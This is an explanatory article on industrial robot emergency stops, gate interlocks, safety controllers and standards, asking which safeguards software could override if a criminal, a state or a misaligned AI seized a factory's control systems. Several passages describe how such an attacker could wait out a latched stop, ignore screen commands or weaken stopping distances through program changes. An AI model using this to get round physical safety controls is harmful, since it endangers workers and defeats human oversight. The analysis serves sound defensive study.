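# Emergency Stops and Safety Interlocks on Industrial Robots: What Software Can Override, and Whether They Would Limit a Seized Factory

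## How a robot cell is controlled and stopped

An industrial robot is a motor-driven arm that a factory can program for different jobs, such as welding a seam, painting a car door or stacking boxes on a pallet. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines it as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes", where an axis is a joint or slide that moves on its own. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's worldwide association, uses that definition for its yearly count. According to the federation's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), a record 5 million robots were in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and more than double the number seven years before. Factories installed over 600,000 robots that year, 59% of them in China, and the federation expects yearly installations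 to reach 806,000 in 2029. Electronics makers and the car industry each took just under a quarter of the robots installed in 2024, and makers of metal goods and machinery took another 16% (Müller, *World Robotics 2025*, 2025).

An ordinary robot arm cannot sense a person in its path. It moves to the positions in its program, often at a couple of metres a second, and a large arm weighs more than a tonne. Factories therefore surround it with safeguards, including fences, switches on the gates, light beams across the openings and red emergency stop buttons within reach. A robot cell consists of one or more robots with their tools, controller and safeguards.

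### One welding cell

In a cell that welds steel frames for car seats, a fence encloses the robot. The fence has a gate for technicians on one side and an opening where a worker loads parts on another. The worker lays tubes and brackets in a fixture on a turntable, steps back and presses a button. Clamps close on the parts, the table makes a half turn, and the robot welds behind a screen while the worker removes the finished frame and loads the next set of parts. Occasionally someone has to go in through the gate to clean the welding torch, change a worn tip or free a jammed frame.

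The arm has six joints. An electric motor turns each joint through a gearbox, and a sensor on the motor, the encoder, measures the angle. Each motor also has a brake, which a spring presses shut unless an electric current holds it open. If someone switches off the power or a cable breaks, the brakes close and the arm stays up instead of sagging onto whatever is below it.

The robot controller, a cabinet outside the fence, contains a computer and the drives, the power electronics that feed current to the motors. The computer runs the robot program, essentially a list of positions, speeds and actions such as striking the welding arc. Many times a second, it calculates where each joint should be, compares that with the encoder's reading and corrects the current. A separate industrial computer, the line's programmable logic controller (PLC), handles the rest of the cell. It reads the buttons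 and sensors, closes the clamps, turns the table and signals to the robot controller which program to run for the frame in the fixture. In a line of ten such cells, the PLC also synchronizes them.

To teach the robot a new weld, a technician takes a handheld teaching unit into the cell, steers the arm to each point with keys or a joystick, and stores the position. The unit has its own red emergency stop button and an enabling switch, which the technician has to keep half pressed for the arm to move. Letting go of the switch or squeezing it hard stops the arm, because a frightened person may do either.

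Finally, the plant network links the robot controller and the PLC to the operators' screens, the engineers' computers and the servers that hold programs and production records. Factories have growing reasons to connect their machines this way. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* lists artificial intelligence first, including software that predicts breakdowns from patterns in large datasets. Such software needs a steady supply of data from the machines, and a connection that carries this data can often also be used to load new programs onto them.

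### Control system and safety system

The robot program, the PLC, the drives and the screens form the control system, which runs the cell. The safety system only has to bring the cell to a safe state when something dangerous happens. For a welding robot, that means standing still with no power to the motors.

The control system also stops the robot routinely, such as at the end of a weld, when the fixture is empty, or when an operator touches "pause". But these stops depend on software. The motors still have power, so the next instruction or a fault in the program can set the arm moving again. A technician whose head is next to the torch needs a stop that holds even if the controller's computer crashes or calculates a wrong position. The safety system therefore has to act on the motor power regardless of what the control system commands. In a sound design, the arm moves only when the control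 system commands the movement and the safety system permits it.

A more mundane reason for keeping the control and safety systems apart is that engineers constantly change the control system, for a new seat model, a faster cycle or a software update, and any change can introduce a fault. The safety system is smaller, and engineers prefer to leave it alone once it has been tested. The two systems have separate functions but need not have separate hardware. In older cells the safety system was a set of switches and relays. In many newer ones it is a program, which may run in the same cabinet as the control program and exchange signals over the same cable. How separate the two are then depends on how the manufacturer built them.

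### What happens when somebody opens the gate

Engineers call each protection of this kind a safety function, and they divide it into detection, decision and reaction. Suppose a frame jams and a technician opens the gate while the robot is still moving.

Current flows through a switch on the gate as long as the gate is shut. Opening the gate interrupts the current, which stops the cell. A cut cable or a loose plug also interrupts it, so the cell sometimes stops even though the gate is shut, but it does not keep running with a broken safeguard. Gate switches on dangerous machines usually have two sets of contacts, so that the protection still works if one set sticks.

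In principle, the robot may run only if current is coming from the gate. But someone teaching the robot has to work inside the cell with the gate open, so the logic must also read a selector switch for automatic or manual operation. In manual operation, it must require the enabling switch instead of the closed gate. Relays can do this, and so can a safety controller, which is a programmable controller with duplicated circuits and built-in self-tests.

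Contactors, the heavy relays in the supply to the drives, then open and disconnect the motor power, and the brakes close. Many newer drives have a function called safe torque off, which stops the motor producing torque without disconnecting the mains. Often the drives first slow the arm under power for a moment, which is gentler on the gearboxes than braking a heavy arm abruptly at speed.

All of this takes time. The switch, the logic and the contactors may need some tens of milliseconds between them, and the arm needs longer to come to rest, for a big robot at full speed a second or more. Designers turn that time into a distance. The usual formula for a person who walks towards the danger is

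S = 1.6 m/s × T + C,

where S is the smallest permissible distance between the safeguard and the moving parts, 1.6 metres a second is an assumed walking speed, T is the whole time from detection to standstill, and C is an allowance for a hand or arm that reaches past the safeguard before it responds. If the seat-frame cell takes half a second to stop, a walking person covers 0.8 metres in that time. A light curtain, the row of beams across an opening that triggers a stop when something interrupts it, must then stand at least 0.8 metres plus the allowance from anything that could hit the worker.

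Closing the gate does not start the robot again, because a colleague might have shut it with the technician still inside. Somebody has to check that the cell is empty and then press a reset button, which the installer should have put where nobody can reach it from inside the fence. A start command from the control system has no effect until this manual reset is done.

Other safeguards also have three parts, detection, decision and reaction, but implement them differently. A light curtain detects an intrusion when something interrupts its beam. An emergency stop relies on a person to detect the danger and press the red button, which in the classic design sends the stop signal through wires alone. In a robot that stops when it bumps into someone, all three parts can be inside the robot. In every case, one failed part is enough to disable the whole function. Finding out what software could do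 to a safeguard therefore means checking each part for software.

### Robots without a fence

Some industrial robots work without a fence. Collaborative robots, or cobots, are designed for use close to people and usually rely on power and force limiting, which keeps any contact with a person below the level that causes pain or injury. Cobots made up 10.5% of the industrial robots that factories installed in 2023, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *How Robots Work alongside Humans*, and the federation's *Collaborative Robots* puts the number at 57,040. More recent sales figures suggest that the share has not changed much. The market research firm Interact Analysis counted nearly 58,000 cobots shipped in 2025, according to Industrial Technology's *Cobot shipments will more than double by 2030* (2026). Its figure for industrial robots sold that year is about 550,000, according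 to Wiley Industry News' *Forecast* (2026). That is roughly one in ten, whether or not the larger figure includes cobots.

These figures are shares of one year's sales. Cobots probably make up a smaller share of the 5 million robots already at work, because they were rare until well into the 2010s and many older machines are still running. The typical factory robot still needs a fence or an equivalent safeguard.

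The federation also writes that cobots most often need no additional safety measures on the factory floor. As a trade association, it has an interest in making that claim, which is true only of some jobs. A slow, light arm that moves plastic caps may need no other protection, but if the same arm holds a knife or a welding torch, even a gentle touch can injure someone.

### A factory that obeys someone else

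Safeguards exist for accidents, such as a worker standing in the wrong place, a programming mistake or a broken cable. In a seized factory, someone other than the owner has taken over the ordinary control software. The attacker could be a criminal group, a hostile state or a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers did not intend. The possibility has drawn serious attention, including a paper on hijacked robots from RAND, an American research institute. The attacker can change robot programs, command the PLC, alter what the operators see on their screens and rewrite the production schedule. But the attacker has nobody on the floor to press a reset button, shut a gate, lay parts in a fixture or carry a new torch to the cell, and the employees who could do these things work for the owner.

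To judge how useful a safeguard is against such an attacker, it helps to ask whether a command can undo it, whether it limits what work the attacker can give the robots, and whether the cell needs a willing person to keep running.

Whether a command can undo a safeguard depends on what lies between the detection and the motor power. If a red button directly interrupts the current to a contactor, no message on the plant network can close that contactor again while the button is pressed. If the safeguard is a speed limit in a configuration file, someone can edit the file, and much depends on whether that takes a password, a physical key, or a visit to the cabinet. An attacker might also either prevent a stop or restart the cell after a stop that worked, and a safeguard can be strong against one of these and weak against the other.

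Protecting people from a robot is different from restricting the tasks it can do. Factories buy industrial robots because they are, in ISO's definition, reprogrammable and multipurpose. The gate switch on the welding cell permits motion when the gate is shut, whether the arm is joining seat frames or doing something the owner never ordered. As long as nobody goes in, nothing triggers the safety system. Safeguards that confine the arm to a certain space, or limit its speed or force, do narrow the range of possible jobs somewhat, although their designers did not intend this.

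The need for a willing person comes partly from the safety system and partly from the work itself. After somebody opens the gate, the cell stays stopped until somebody resets it. The seat-frame cell also needs a worker at the turntable for every frame. That worker would have to be willing or unaware that anything had changed, and an attacker who controls the screens may be able to keep the worker unaware for a while. In most places factories have far more people than robots. The International Federation of Robotics counts about one robot for every 66 manufacturing employees worldwide (152 per 10,000) and one for every nine or ten in South Korea (1,066 per 10,000), which has the highest density. These averages include plants with no robots, so they are a poor guide to any particular cell. A cell with conveyors at both ends and an automatic torch cleaner might weld unattended through the night,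 until a part jams.

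## Stops made of wire and relays, up to 2002

At the end of the 1990s almost every machine builder still used a hardwired safety system, made of switches, wires and relays with no program between the switch and the motor power. *There's safety in machines* (2007), a ten-year retrospective in the American trade magazine Control Design, reports that this was true even of builders whose control systems already used digital networks. These circuits are the clearest case of a stop that software cannot undo, and engineers still build them, so a seized factory may well contain them.

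### From the red button to the brakes

Suppose the welding cell for seat frames dates from that time. A clamp has failed to open, the arm is swinging towards it, and the worker at the turntable hits the red button.

The red cap of an emergency stop button covers two electrical contacts, which stay closed while the cell runs. Pressing the cap moves a rigid plunger that forces them apart. Many ordinary switches use a spring to separate the contacts, but a spring can break, or may be too weak to separate contacts that a surge of current has welded together. The standard for emergency stops, ISO 13850, therefore requires direct opening action, meaning that the button's movement separates the contacts through rigid parts. The button also latches, so it stays down after the worker lets go. The first edition of the standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), prohibits any button that can latch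 without triggering the stop.

Each contact has its own loop of wire, or channel, and both channels lead to a safety relay in the control cabinet. A relay is a switch that an electromagnet holds closed while current flows through its coil. When the current stops, a spring opens the switch. The safety relay contains one such switch for each channel. These switches feed the coils of two contactors, which are wired in series in the power supply to the robot's drives, so that either can cut the power alone. Once the contactors open, the motors lose power and the brakes close on the joints. The stop must also cut the current to the brake coils, or the brakes would stay open and a raised arm would sink. ISO therefore lists the brakes among the parts that achieve the emergency stop, along with the button and the contactors.

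Early machines had a single contactor in the stop circuit. After enough switching, its contacts can weld shut, and the machine then keeps running even when someone presses the stop button. Engineers responded by combining three contactors that monitored one another, and the German company Pilz developed the first safety relay from these combinations.

The safety relay checks both contactors before it resets, because if one failed unnoticed, only the other would be left to cut the power. The check depends on force-guided contacts. The trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety (2005) explains that these contacts are linked, so when one sticks or welds, the others cannot move either. Each contactor has a small auxiliary contact that closes only when its main contacts have opened, and the relay's reset circuit runs through both auxiliary contacts. If one contactor welds shut, the other still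 cuts the power and the arm stops, but the welded contactor's auxiliary contact stays open, so pressing reset does nothing. The cell stays off until a technician replaces the contactor.

This check takes place only when the contactors switch. Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *Functional safety of machine controls*, a manual from the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, analyse a circuit with three emergency stop buttons, a safety relay and two contactors. They assume that someone starts the machine about twice a month and presses each button at least once a year. If more than two faults build up between two such occasions, the stop can fail. A highly automated cell that runs for months without interruption therefore needs scheduled tests, because people no longer switch it on and off as they did with older cells.

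### Why a command has no effect

As with the gate switch, the robot runs only while current flows through this chain, so a cut wire stops the cell just as the button does. Engineers call this the closed-circuit principle. A short circuit is more dangerous, because two wires crushed together may let current flow past the open contact of a pressed button. With two channels, the safety relay can detect current leaking from one to the other. Hauke and colleagues assume that such checks catch 90% of the dangerous faults in the buttons and contactors of their example.

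If an attacker who controls both the PLC and the robot controller sends a start command while the button is down, the drives cannot carry it out because they have no power. The contactors close only when current flows through their coils, and that current must pass through the safety relay, which stays off as long as the button's contacts are open.

An ordinary PLC can still be part of such a circuit. In a gate circuit that Hauke and colleagues describe, the PLC can switch off the two contactors through its own relay if it finds a fault, but it cannot override the safety relay to switch them on.

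The choice of parts matters as much as the wiring. When a relay's coil carries no current, nothing pulls its contacts closed. A transistor, the electronic switch inside drives and computers, can fail and suddenly start to conduct by itself. Designers who replace relays with electronics therefore have to add circuits that control this fault.

### Stop categories

Cutting the power at once is not always the safest way to stop a machine. A heavy drum may keep turning for a long time without power, whereas its motor could brake it quickly. Engineers therefore distinguish three stop categories, which Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* explains with answers from several manufacturers. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop uses the motors to bring the machine to rest, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop is also a controlled stop but leaves the power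 on, as in a normal pause in production.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Category 2 does not qualify because the machine could restart without human action.

In a Category 1 emergency stop, software can help control the braking, but Hauke and colleagues show how a designer can limit its role. In their example, pressing the button opens two relays. One signals a PLC, which signals the drive to slow the motor. The other starts a timer, made from a relay and a capacitor, that opens the main contactor after a fixed delay, whatever the PLC does. Normally the motor has already stopped by then. If the PLC has crashed, or someone has altered its program, the motor may run until the delay ends and the contactor cuts its power. An attacker could therefore postpone this stop by no more than the delay, and could not change the delay from the network.

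A magnetic gripper that lost its current would drop whatever it was holding, so ISO 13850 allows devices such as magnetic chucks and brakes to keep working during an emergency stop.

### What ISO 13850 requires

ISO based the 1996 edition of its emergency stop standard on a European standard of 1992 and revised it in 2006 and 2015, but the core requirements have hardly changed. The emergency stop must override all other functions in every operating mode, except that it must not hinder the release of trapped people. A stop stays in force until somebody resets it, and until then no start command may take effect, whether "intended, unintended or unexpected" in the words of the 1996 edition. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006) allows a reset only at the place where somebody triggered the stop. If people have pressed several buttons, they must release each one.

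Resetting the emergency stop must only allow the machine to be restarted by a separate start command. An attacker with nobody on the factory floor cannot release a latched button through software. But the attacker can wait until an employee releases it because the problem seems to be over, and then use software to send the start command.

The standards require a physical emergency stop button and do not permit one on a touchscreen, according to Control Design. The "stop" on an operator's screen is therefore an ordinary command to the control system. In a seized factory, it would go to the attacker's software, which could ignore it.

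ISO has never treated the emergency stop as the main protection. The 1996 edition of its *Safety of machinery* standard calls it a backup measure, and the 2015 edition calls it "a complementary protective measure" that must not replace guards or other safety functions. This is because someone at the welding cell has to notice the danger, reach the button and press it, and a fast arm may hit someone first. According to a note in the 2015 edition, the emergency stop does not count as a safeguard against unexpected start-up either. A technician who climbs into the cell should not rely on a pressed button outside, because a colleague could release it without knowing anyone is inside.

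### Gates and light curtains

Gate interlocks and light curtains trigger a protective stop without anyone having to notice the danger. In the simplest gate circuit that Hauke and colleagues describe, opening the gate forces a single switch open, which cuts the current to a single contactor. They calculate 1.1 dangerous failures per million hours, or about one in a century of continuous operation. Their most reliable gate circuit has two switches per gate, a safety relay and two contactors. The gate pushes one switch open as it moves and releases the other, so a bent bracket is unlikely to disable both in the same way. That circuit fails dangerously only a few times in a billion hours, less than a hundredth as often. These figures cover only parts that wear out or break, and do not account for people deliberately changing the circuit.

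These circuits were reliable but not always convenient. Control Design reported in 2002 that if a machine had 20 emergency stops and a gate switch wired in series, one open contact stopped everything, and finding that contact on a large machine could take a while.

The stop signal from a light curtain can take the same hardwired path as the signal from a gate switch. But the curtain, a row of light transmitters facing a row of receivers, contains electronics that may fail with the output still on. Hauke and colleagues describe a circuit that checks individual light beams before every start. A PLC briefly switches off the transmitters, and the machine can start only if the receivers respond. If the PLC fails during operation, a blocked beam still cuts the power through a relay that does not depend on the PLC.

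The curtain also has to stand far enough away. A manufacturer's manual on the website ManualsHive works out the distance according to the 1999 American safety standard for robots. The machine and its controls need 0.06 seconds to stop, and the light curtain takes another 0.037 seconds to respond. At 1,600 millimetres a second, a person covers 155 millimetres in that time. The beams are close enough together to detect anything at least 30 millimetres thick, but fingers can get some way through before something thicker follows, so the standard adds an allowance of 3.4 × (30 − 6.875) = 79 millimetres:

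S = 1,600 mm/s × (0.06 s + 0.037 s) + 79 mm = 234 mm.

The international rule is stricter at such short range. It uses a hand speed of 2,000 millimetres a second and a different allowance, 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 millimetres, according to the text of ISO 13855 in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2019). For the same curtain and machine, the minimum distance is 322 millimetres.

Few large robots stop in 0.06 seconds, and coarser sensors need a much larger allowance. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), a guide from the German accident insurers' association, calculates the distance for an industrial robot that takes 0.3 seconds to stop. It allows 480 millimetres for walking and 850 for an outstretched arm, which the sensor cannot reliably detect. It adds another 120 for measurement error and for how far a body part must enter the zone before the sensor detects it. The total is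 1,450 millimetres.

These calculations rest on assumptions that may not hold. The international standard does not cover people who run, jump or fall towards the machine, and it warns that stopping times can grow as parts age. Stopping time also depends on the arm's speed and load. If an installer measured it with the original welding program, instead of at the robot's full speed and load, a faster program or a heavier part would make the arm stop later than the calculation assumes. The light curtain would still work, but a person could reach the arm before it stopped. An attacker could therefore weaken a hardwired safeguard by changing only the robot program.

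*Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a technical manual from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes an accident that shows what can happen without a manual reset. A service worker cleaned the reflector of a light beam while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean reflector made the sensor signal that the path was clear, and the robot resumed its program and struck the worker.

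How well a manual reset resists software depends on its wiring. If the reset button connects directly to the safety relay, nobody can operate it over the network. Some designs pass the signal through a PLC instead. Hauke and colleagues describe one in which the PLC accepts a press only if its duration is within set limits. This catches a jammed button but would not stop an attacker who had rewritten the PLC's program. An emergency stop button is less exposed because it latches and somebody has to release it by hand. A gate does not latch, so once it is closed, the reset may be the only thing that keeps the cell from starting.

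### Limits without a signal

Some protections work without sensors or switches. The simplest is the fence, which keeps people out whether or not the cell has power. Within the fenced area, OSHA distinguishes the maximum space, which the arm could reach, from the restricted space, to which limiting devices confine it. One such device is the mechanical end stop, typically a steel block that a joint runs into. A robot can also have limits set in software, but only a person with tools can move a steel block.

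The arm's strength is another limit. Each model's motors, gears and joints are built for a certain load, and no program will make a robot built for 10 kilograms lift an engine block. That rules out some kinds of retasking. The robot can still be dangerous, because the danger depends more on the tool than on the weight the arm can lift. OSHA points out that even robots with a payload of 3 kilograms can be used in very dangerous applications.

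Fuses limit the power in a similar way. A fuse melts when the current stays above its rating for too long, which protects cables and equipment from overheating. It must let through the current the robot needs for its hardest regular work, so it would not stop the robot from doing a different job that needed no more power.

The power disconnect, a main switch that cuts the whole cell off from the mains, is more drastic. Technicians can padlock it in the off position and keep the key while they work. In one of OSHA's accident reports, a worker accidentally tripped the power switch while a colleague was servicing an assembly robot, and the arm hit the colleague's hand. A padlock on the switch would have prevented it. Some energy remains after the mains is off, for example in capacitors, springs and pressurised cylinders, and technicians have to release or block it separately.

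A locked disconnect also turns off the robot controller's computer, as long as the cabinet has no separate supply. The emergency stop removes power from the motors but usually leaves that computer running so that production can resume quickly. In a seized cell, the attacker would still control the computer and could act after the next reset. With the disconnect locked off, whoever holds the key decides when the cell gets power again.

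### The 1997 edition of NFPA 79

NFPA 79 is the US electrical standard for industrial machinery, published by the National Fire Protection Association. According to Control Design, its 1997 edition required category 0 emergency stops to consist of hardwired electromechanical components and to immediately remove power from all the machine's actuators, the parts that produce motion, such as motors and cylinders. For category 1 and 2 stops, the standard allowed controllers that run software, although many builders added a hardwired circuit in parallel.

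Thomas Pilz, who was running the Pilz company's North American operation, told a magazine around 2000 that safety technology in the United States was less sophisticated than in Europe, mainly because NFPA 79 restricted programmable safety controllers. His company sold safety equipment, so he had a commercial interest in the matter. The 2002 edition of the standard relaxed the restrictions.

The 1997 rule probably came more from doubts about the reliability of electronics than from fear of intruders, but it protected against both. A category 0 emergency stop that complied with it had no program to alter. The rule did not guarantee this for category 1 stops, which were protected only if the builder had included a hardwired circuit like the timer in the German example.

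### What the wiring leaves open

A hardwired safety system acts only when someone presses a button, opens a gate or blocks a beam, so giving the robot different work does not trigger it. Employees would have to notice that something was wrong and decide to stop the robot. A cell that runs unattended at night may have nobody close enough to do either.

Each button also stops only part of the factory, which ISO calls its span of control. A designer may give every cell in a line its own emergency stop or have one button stop several cells. If each of ten cells has its own button, pressing one leaves nine cells running under the attacker's control. To stop the whole line, employees would have to go from cell to cell or cut the supply further upstream.

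Anyone who can open the cabinet or a button's housing can change the circuit. The electrical manufacturer Eaton warns that a bridge in the emergency stop button or its input wiring leads to the loss of the safety function. Comparing the two channels reveals some of these changes but not all. An attacker who is present only on the network cannot rewire anything, but employees can, and they sometimes bypass safeguards that slow them down. A cell that someone altered years ago for convenience may therefore lack its hardwired protection when an attacker takes control of the factory's software, and the operators' screens may not show that the protection is missing.

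## Safety controllers replace much of the wiring, 1998 to about 2010

In a hardwired circuit, the wiring determines which motors stop. If the owner of the seat-frame cell wants the gate to stop the neighbouring conveyor as well, an electrician has to run new cables and probably add a relay. In a cell with a safety controller, the gate switches, the red buttons and the light curtain connect to the controller's inputs, and a program uses those inputs to determine which motors may have power. An engineer can change that program on a laptop. In Control Design's *NFPA 79* (2003), Vince Gunkel of the machine tool builder Heller points out that hardwired relays cost more to change over each time a customer's production needs change.

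A safety controller reads each device separately, so its program can also show technicians why a machine has stopped. With a series circuit, they had to hunt for the open contact. The controller can report, for example, that a gate key is not fully inserted or that a light curtain is drifting out of alignment (Christopher, *Machine Safety Update*, 2006). Safety relays remained a cheap choice for simple machines, but according to the trade magazine *Efficient Plant*, they become less flexible and take up more room once a machine has several zones.

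### Inside a safety controller

An ordinary PLC usually has one processor and, for each output, one transistor or relay that switches the current. If the processor freezes, the outputs may stay on. If a transistor fails in the conducting state, the motor keeps running even when the program turns the output off. Either fault can go unnoticed until somebody needs to stop the machine.

A safety controller typically runs its program on two processors, compares their results many times a second, and switches its outputs off if the results differ. According to Control Design, it also has features that set it apart from an ordinary controller: test points in the logic circuits, several devices that can interrupt the current at a typical output, and a power supply designed to fail predictably. Many safety controllers also switch each output off while the machine is running, too briefly for a contactor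 to react, and check that the voltage fell. This test can almost immediately detect a fault that might have stayed hidden for months in a relay circuit.

Builders could get some of this protection from ordinary output modules by wiring the output back to an input, a method that Pat Mosher, a controls engineer at a General Motors truck plant in Detroit, explains in Christopher's article. If the program has switched the output off but the input still detects a voltage, the program opens a relay that cuts power to the whole output module. Mosher also recommends proof tests at fixed intervals, in which a technician or the program switches the output on and off and checks the result.

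### Worn parts and wrong programs

Machine builders needed a way to compare such a controller with relays. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes electrical standards, published the seven parts of IEC 61508 between 1998 and 2000, and a second edition in 2010. The standard covers safety systems with electrical, electronic or programmable parts in any industry, from refineries to railways.

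IEC 61508 distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures. A random hardware failure occurs when a part wears out or breaks at an unpredictable moment, such as when a contact welds shut. Manufacturers can still calculate a failure rate by counting failures across thousands of parts. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, design, program or installation, and it recurs whenever the same circumstances do.

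Suppose a programmer writes a rule that lets the robot in the seat-frame cell move if the gate is closed, or if the selector is on manual and someone is holding the enabling switch half pressed. If a technician is working inside in manual mode and a colleague shuts the gate, the arm can move although nobody is holding the enabling switch. The obvious test doesn't reveal this mistake, because opening the gate in automatic mode still stops the arm. A second processor doesn't help, because it executes the same rule. Checking all eight combinations of gate, selector and enabling switch against the specification does reveal the mistake.

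Mistakes like this have no failure rate to look up, so IEC 61508 regulates how people work. It sets out a safety life cycle of 16 phases. In the first five, engineers list what could go wrong, such as the arm striking someone who has come through the gate, and decide how far to reduce each risk. In the next eight, they specify, design, build and validate the safety functions. The last three cover operation and maintenance, later changes, and scrapping. Anyone who changes the program must return to the earliest phase the change affects and repeat the work from there. The goal is to make each risk tolerable, because the standard assumes that engineers can never reduce it to zero.

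### SIL and PL

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by Safety Integrity Level (SIL), from 1 to 4. To claim a level, engineers calculate the probability of a dangerous failure, check that the structure has enough redundancy, and assess how carefully the manufacturer developed each part. The weakest of these results sets the level, so a controller with excellent hardware but a carelessly written program does not reach SIL 3.

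Two standards apply this approach to machines. IEC 62061, first published in 2005, uses SIL 1 to 3 for machine control systems. ISO 13849-1 uses Performance Levels (PL) a to e, and also covers hydraulic and pneumatic parts. Its European predecessor, EN 954-1, sorted circuits into categories by structure, such as whether they had one channel or two, and gave no failure rates. The 2006 edition of ISO 13849-1 kept the categories and added failure-rate calculations. Designers normally choose one of the two standards for a given safety function.

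Engineers measure a safety function's reliability differently depending on how often it is needed. For the interlock on a gate that technicians open every day, they use the rate of dangerous failures per hour, while for a function needed no more than once a year, they use the probability that it fails when needed.

| SIL | PL | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a dangerous failure, running continuously | Chance of failing when needed (rarely used functions) |
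|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years | no band |
| 1 | b and c | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | not used for machines | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The boundary between PL b and PL c is 3 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour. The simplest gate circuit that Hauke and colleagues describe falls in the PL c band, and their most reliable one reaches PL e. Siemens' *SIRIUS Safety Integrated Application Manual* (2014) states that SIL 3 and PL e require redundancy, and that SIL 2 and PL d sometimes do.

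The parts of a safety function work one after another, so their failure rates add. Suppose the two gate switches together contribute 3 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, the safety controller 1 × 10⁻⁸ and the contactors 5 × 10⁻⁸. The total is 9 × 10⁻⁸, just inside the band for PL e. If the builder buys cheaper contactors with twice the failure rate, the total rises to 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ and the function drops to PL d, however good the controller is.

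### An emergency stop for a mining machine

Mines put emergency stops under program control early, and some of the equipment malfunctioned. According to Sammarco's *Addressing the Safety of Programmable Electronic Mining Systems*, the US mine safety regulator, MSHA, reported 11 incidents involving programmable mining equipment between 1995 and 2001, and Australia recorded 71. In one mishap, the emergency stop did not always work. MSHA at first recommended better training and maintenance, and told operators to watch for odd sequences that might indicate a software fault. In 1995 it turned to researchers at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), who proposed a framework based largely on the life cycle in IEC 61508.

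John Sammarco (2007), in *Programmable Electronic and Hardwired Emergency Shutdown Systems*, then compared a hardwired emergency stop with a programmed one for a hypothetical mining machine. The inputs are illustrative, so the results are useful for comparing designs and do not describe any real machine. The core of the calculation is

PFDavg = λ × T / 2,

where PFDavg is the average probability of failure on demand, λ is the rate of dangerous failures that go undetected, and T is the time between tests. The formula follows from a simple picture. A hidden fault can arise at any time after a test, so the probability that one is present grows steadily from zero to about λ × T just before the next test. The average over the interval is half of that.

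With a single hardwired switch, the probability came to 0.00228, which is SIL 2. If the test interval T were one year, or 8,760 hours, that would mean 5.2 × 10⁻⁷ undetected dangerous failures per hour, about one every 220 years. Monthly testing would divide the probability by twelve, to 0.00019, which is in the SIL 3 band, although the redundancy rules could still limit a single switch to a lower grade.

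Doubling the switches cut the probability by a factor of about four, to 0.00053, which is in the SIL 3 range. It would have fallen by a factor of several hundred if the two switches always failed independently and nothing else in the circuit could fail. In practice, other parts of the circuit can also fail, and the same dust or water can make two identical switches in the same mine fail.

An ordinary controller reached only SIL 1. A safety controller came to 0.00059, which is SIL 3 and nearly the same as the figure for the doubled switches. Self-tests account for much of the difference between the two controllers, because λ includes only undetected faults. If a controller has one dangerous failure per million hours and its tests catch 99% of them, λ falls to 10⁻⁸ per hour. Sammarco also found the programmed emergency stop much simpler to design and validate.

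These results assume that something triggers the stop. Sammarco puts the probability that a person fails to press the button when needed at 0.15. The chance that the stop fails is then about 0.1505 with the safety controller and 0.1519 with the single switch, so the choice of technology hardly matters. Neither design reaches SIL 1, which requires a probability below 0.1, and Sammarco concludes that a machine needs additional independent layers of protection. The 0.15 figure is for someone facing an emergency, and would probably be higher for an employee who merely sees a robot doing an unfamiliar job.

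### NFPA 79 admits software in 2002

The 2002 edition of NFPA 79 kept the old rule for category 0 emergency stops and added an exception. Christopher reprints the clauses. A builder could now use electronic logic, with or without software, together with a communication network, if the equipment was listed for the purpose, meaning a recognised testing organisation had approved it. After any single failure, the system had to shut the machine down in a safe state, keep it from running until the fault was corrected, and prevent an unintended start afterwards. It also had to give protection equivalent to hardwired controls and follow an approved standard, for which an annex cited IEC 61508.

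The final removal of power still had to be "accomplished by means of electromechanical components", which in practice meant contactors, a type of heavy mechanical switch. This guarded against a transistor that fails in the conducting state, but did much less against an altered program. In a hardwired cell, the current for the contactor's coil passes through the safety relay. It could now come from an output of the safety controller instead, and the controller's program then determined when the contactor closed.

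J.B. Titus, who represented Siemens on the NFPA 79 committee, said in Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops* (2006) that the edition also let builders connect an emergency stop device to a safety network. According to the article, the edition allowed category 1 for emergency stops as well.

A year later, Control Design found no upsurge in builders using programmable safety, mainly because American customers still specified hardwired safety circuits. A builder of packaging machines said programmable safety was nice, but the company would not use it until customers asked. The car maker DaimlerChrysler had introduced it successfully, with a support programme that few other companies could match. Its safety engineer Tammy Forman thought few American builders were using it under NFPA 79, because the standard left many details to the designer. By 2006 Christopher was calling the change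 a genuine paradigm shift, and quoted an engineer at International Automation in Canada who saw a safety controller as the only real option for a new press line.

### The drive as the last switch

The requirement for a contactor lasted only one edition. In *Drive Emergency Stop*, a thread on the forum Eng-Tips, an electrical engineer posting as PaulBr quotes an exception from the 2007 edition of NFPA 79. It allows drives and electronic output devices "designed for safety-related functions" to be the final switching element if they comply with the relevant safety standard. A Rockwell Automation application note (2011) dates the exception to September 2006, evidently when the 2007 edition came out, and adds that the international machine standard IEC 60204-1 contains the same change. The 1997 version of IEC 60204-1, which PaulBr owned, still required electromechanical parts.

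Safe torque off made this possible. The motors in most robots turn because the drive feeds them currents that create a rotating magnetic field. Six transistors produce these currents by switching on and off thousands of times a second in a precise pattern, each driven by a stream of pulses. Safe torque off blocks the pulses, so the transistors stay off and the motor produces no torque. In Rockwell's drives, a safety board sits in series with the switching signals, and the drive also has a separate enable input.

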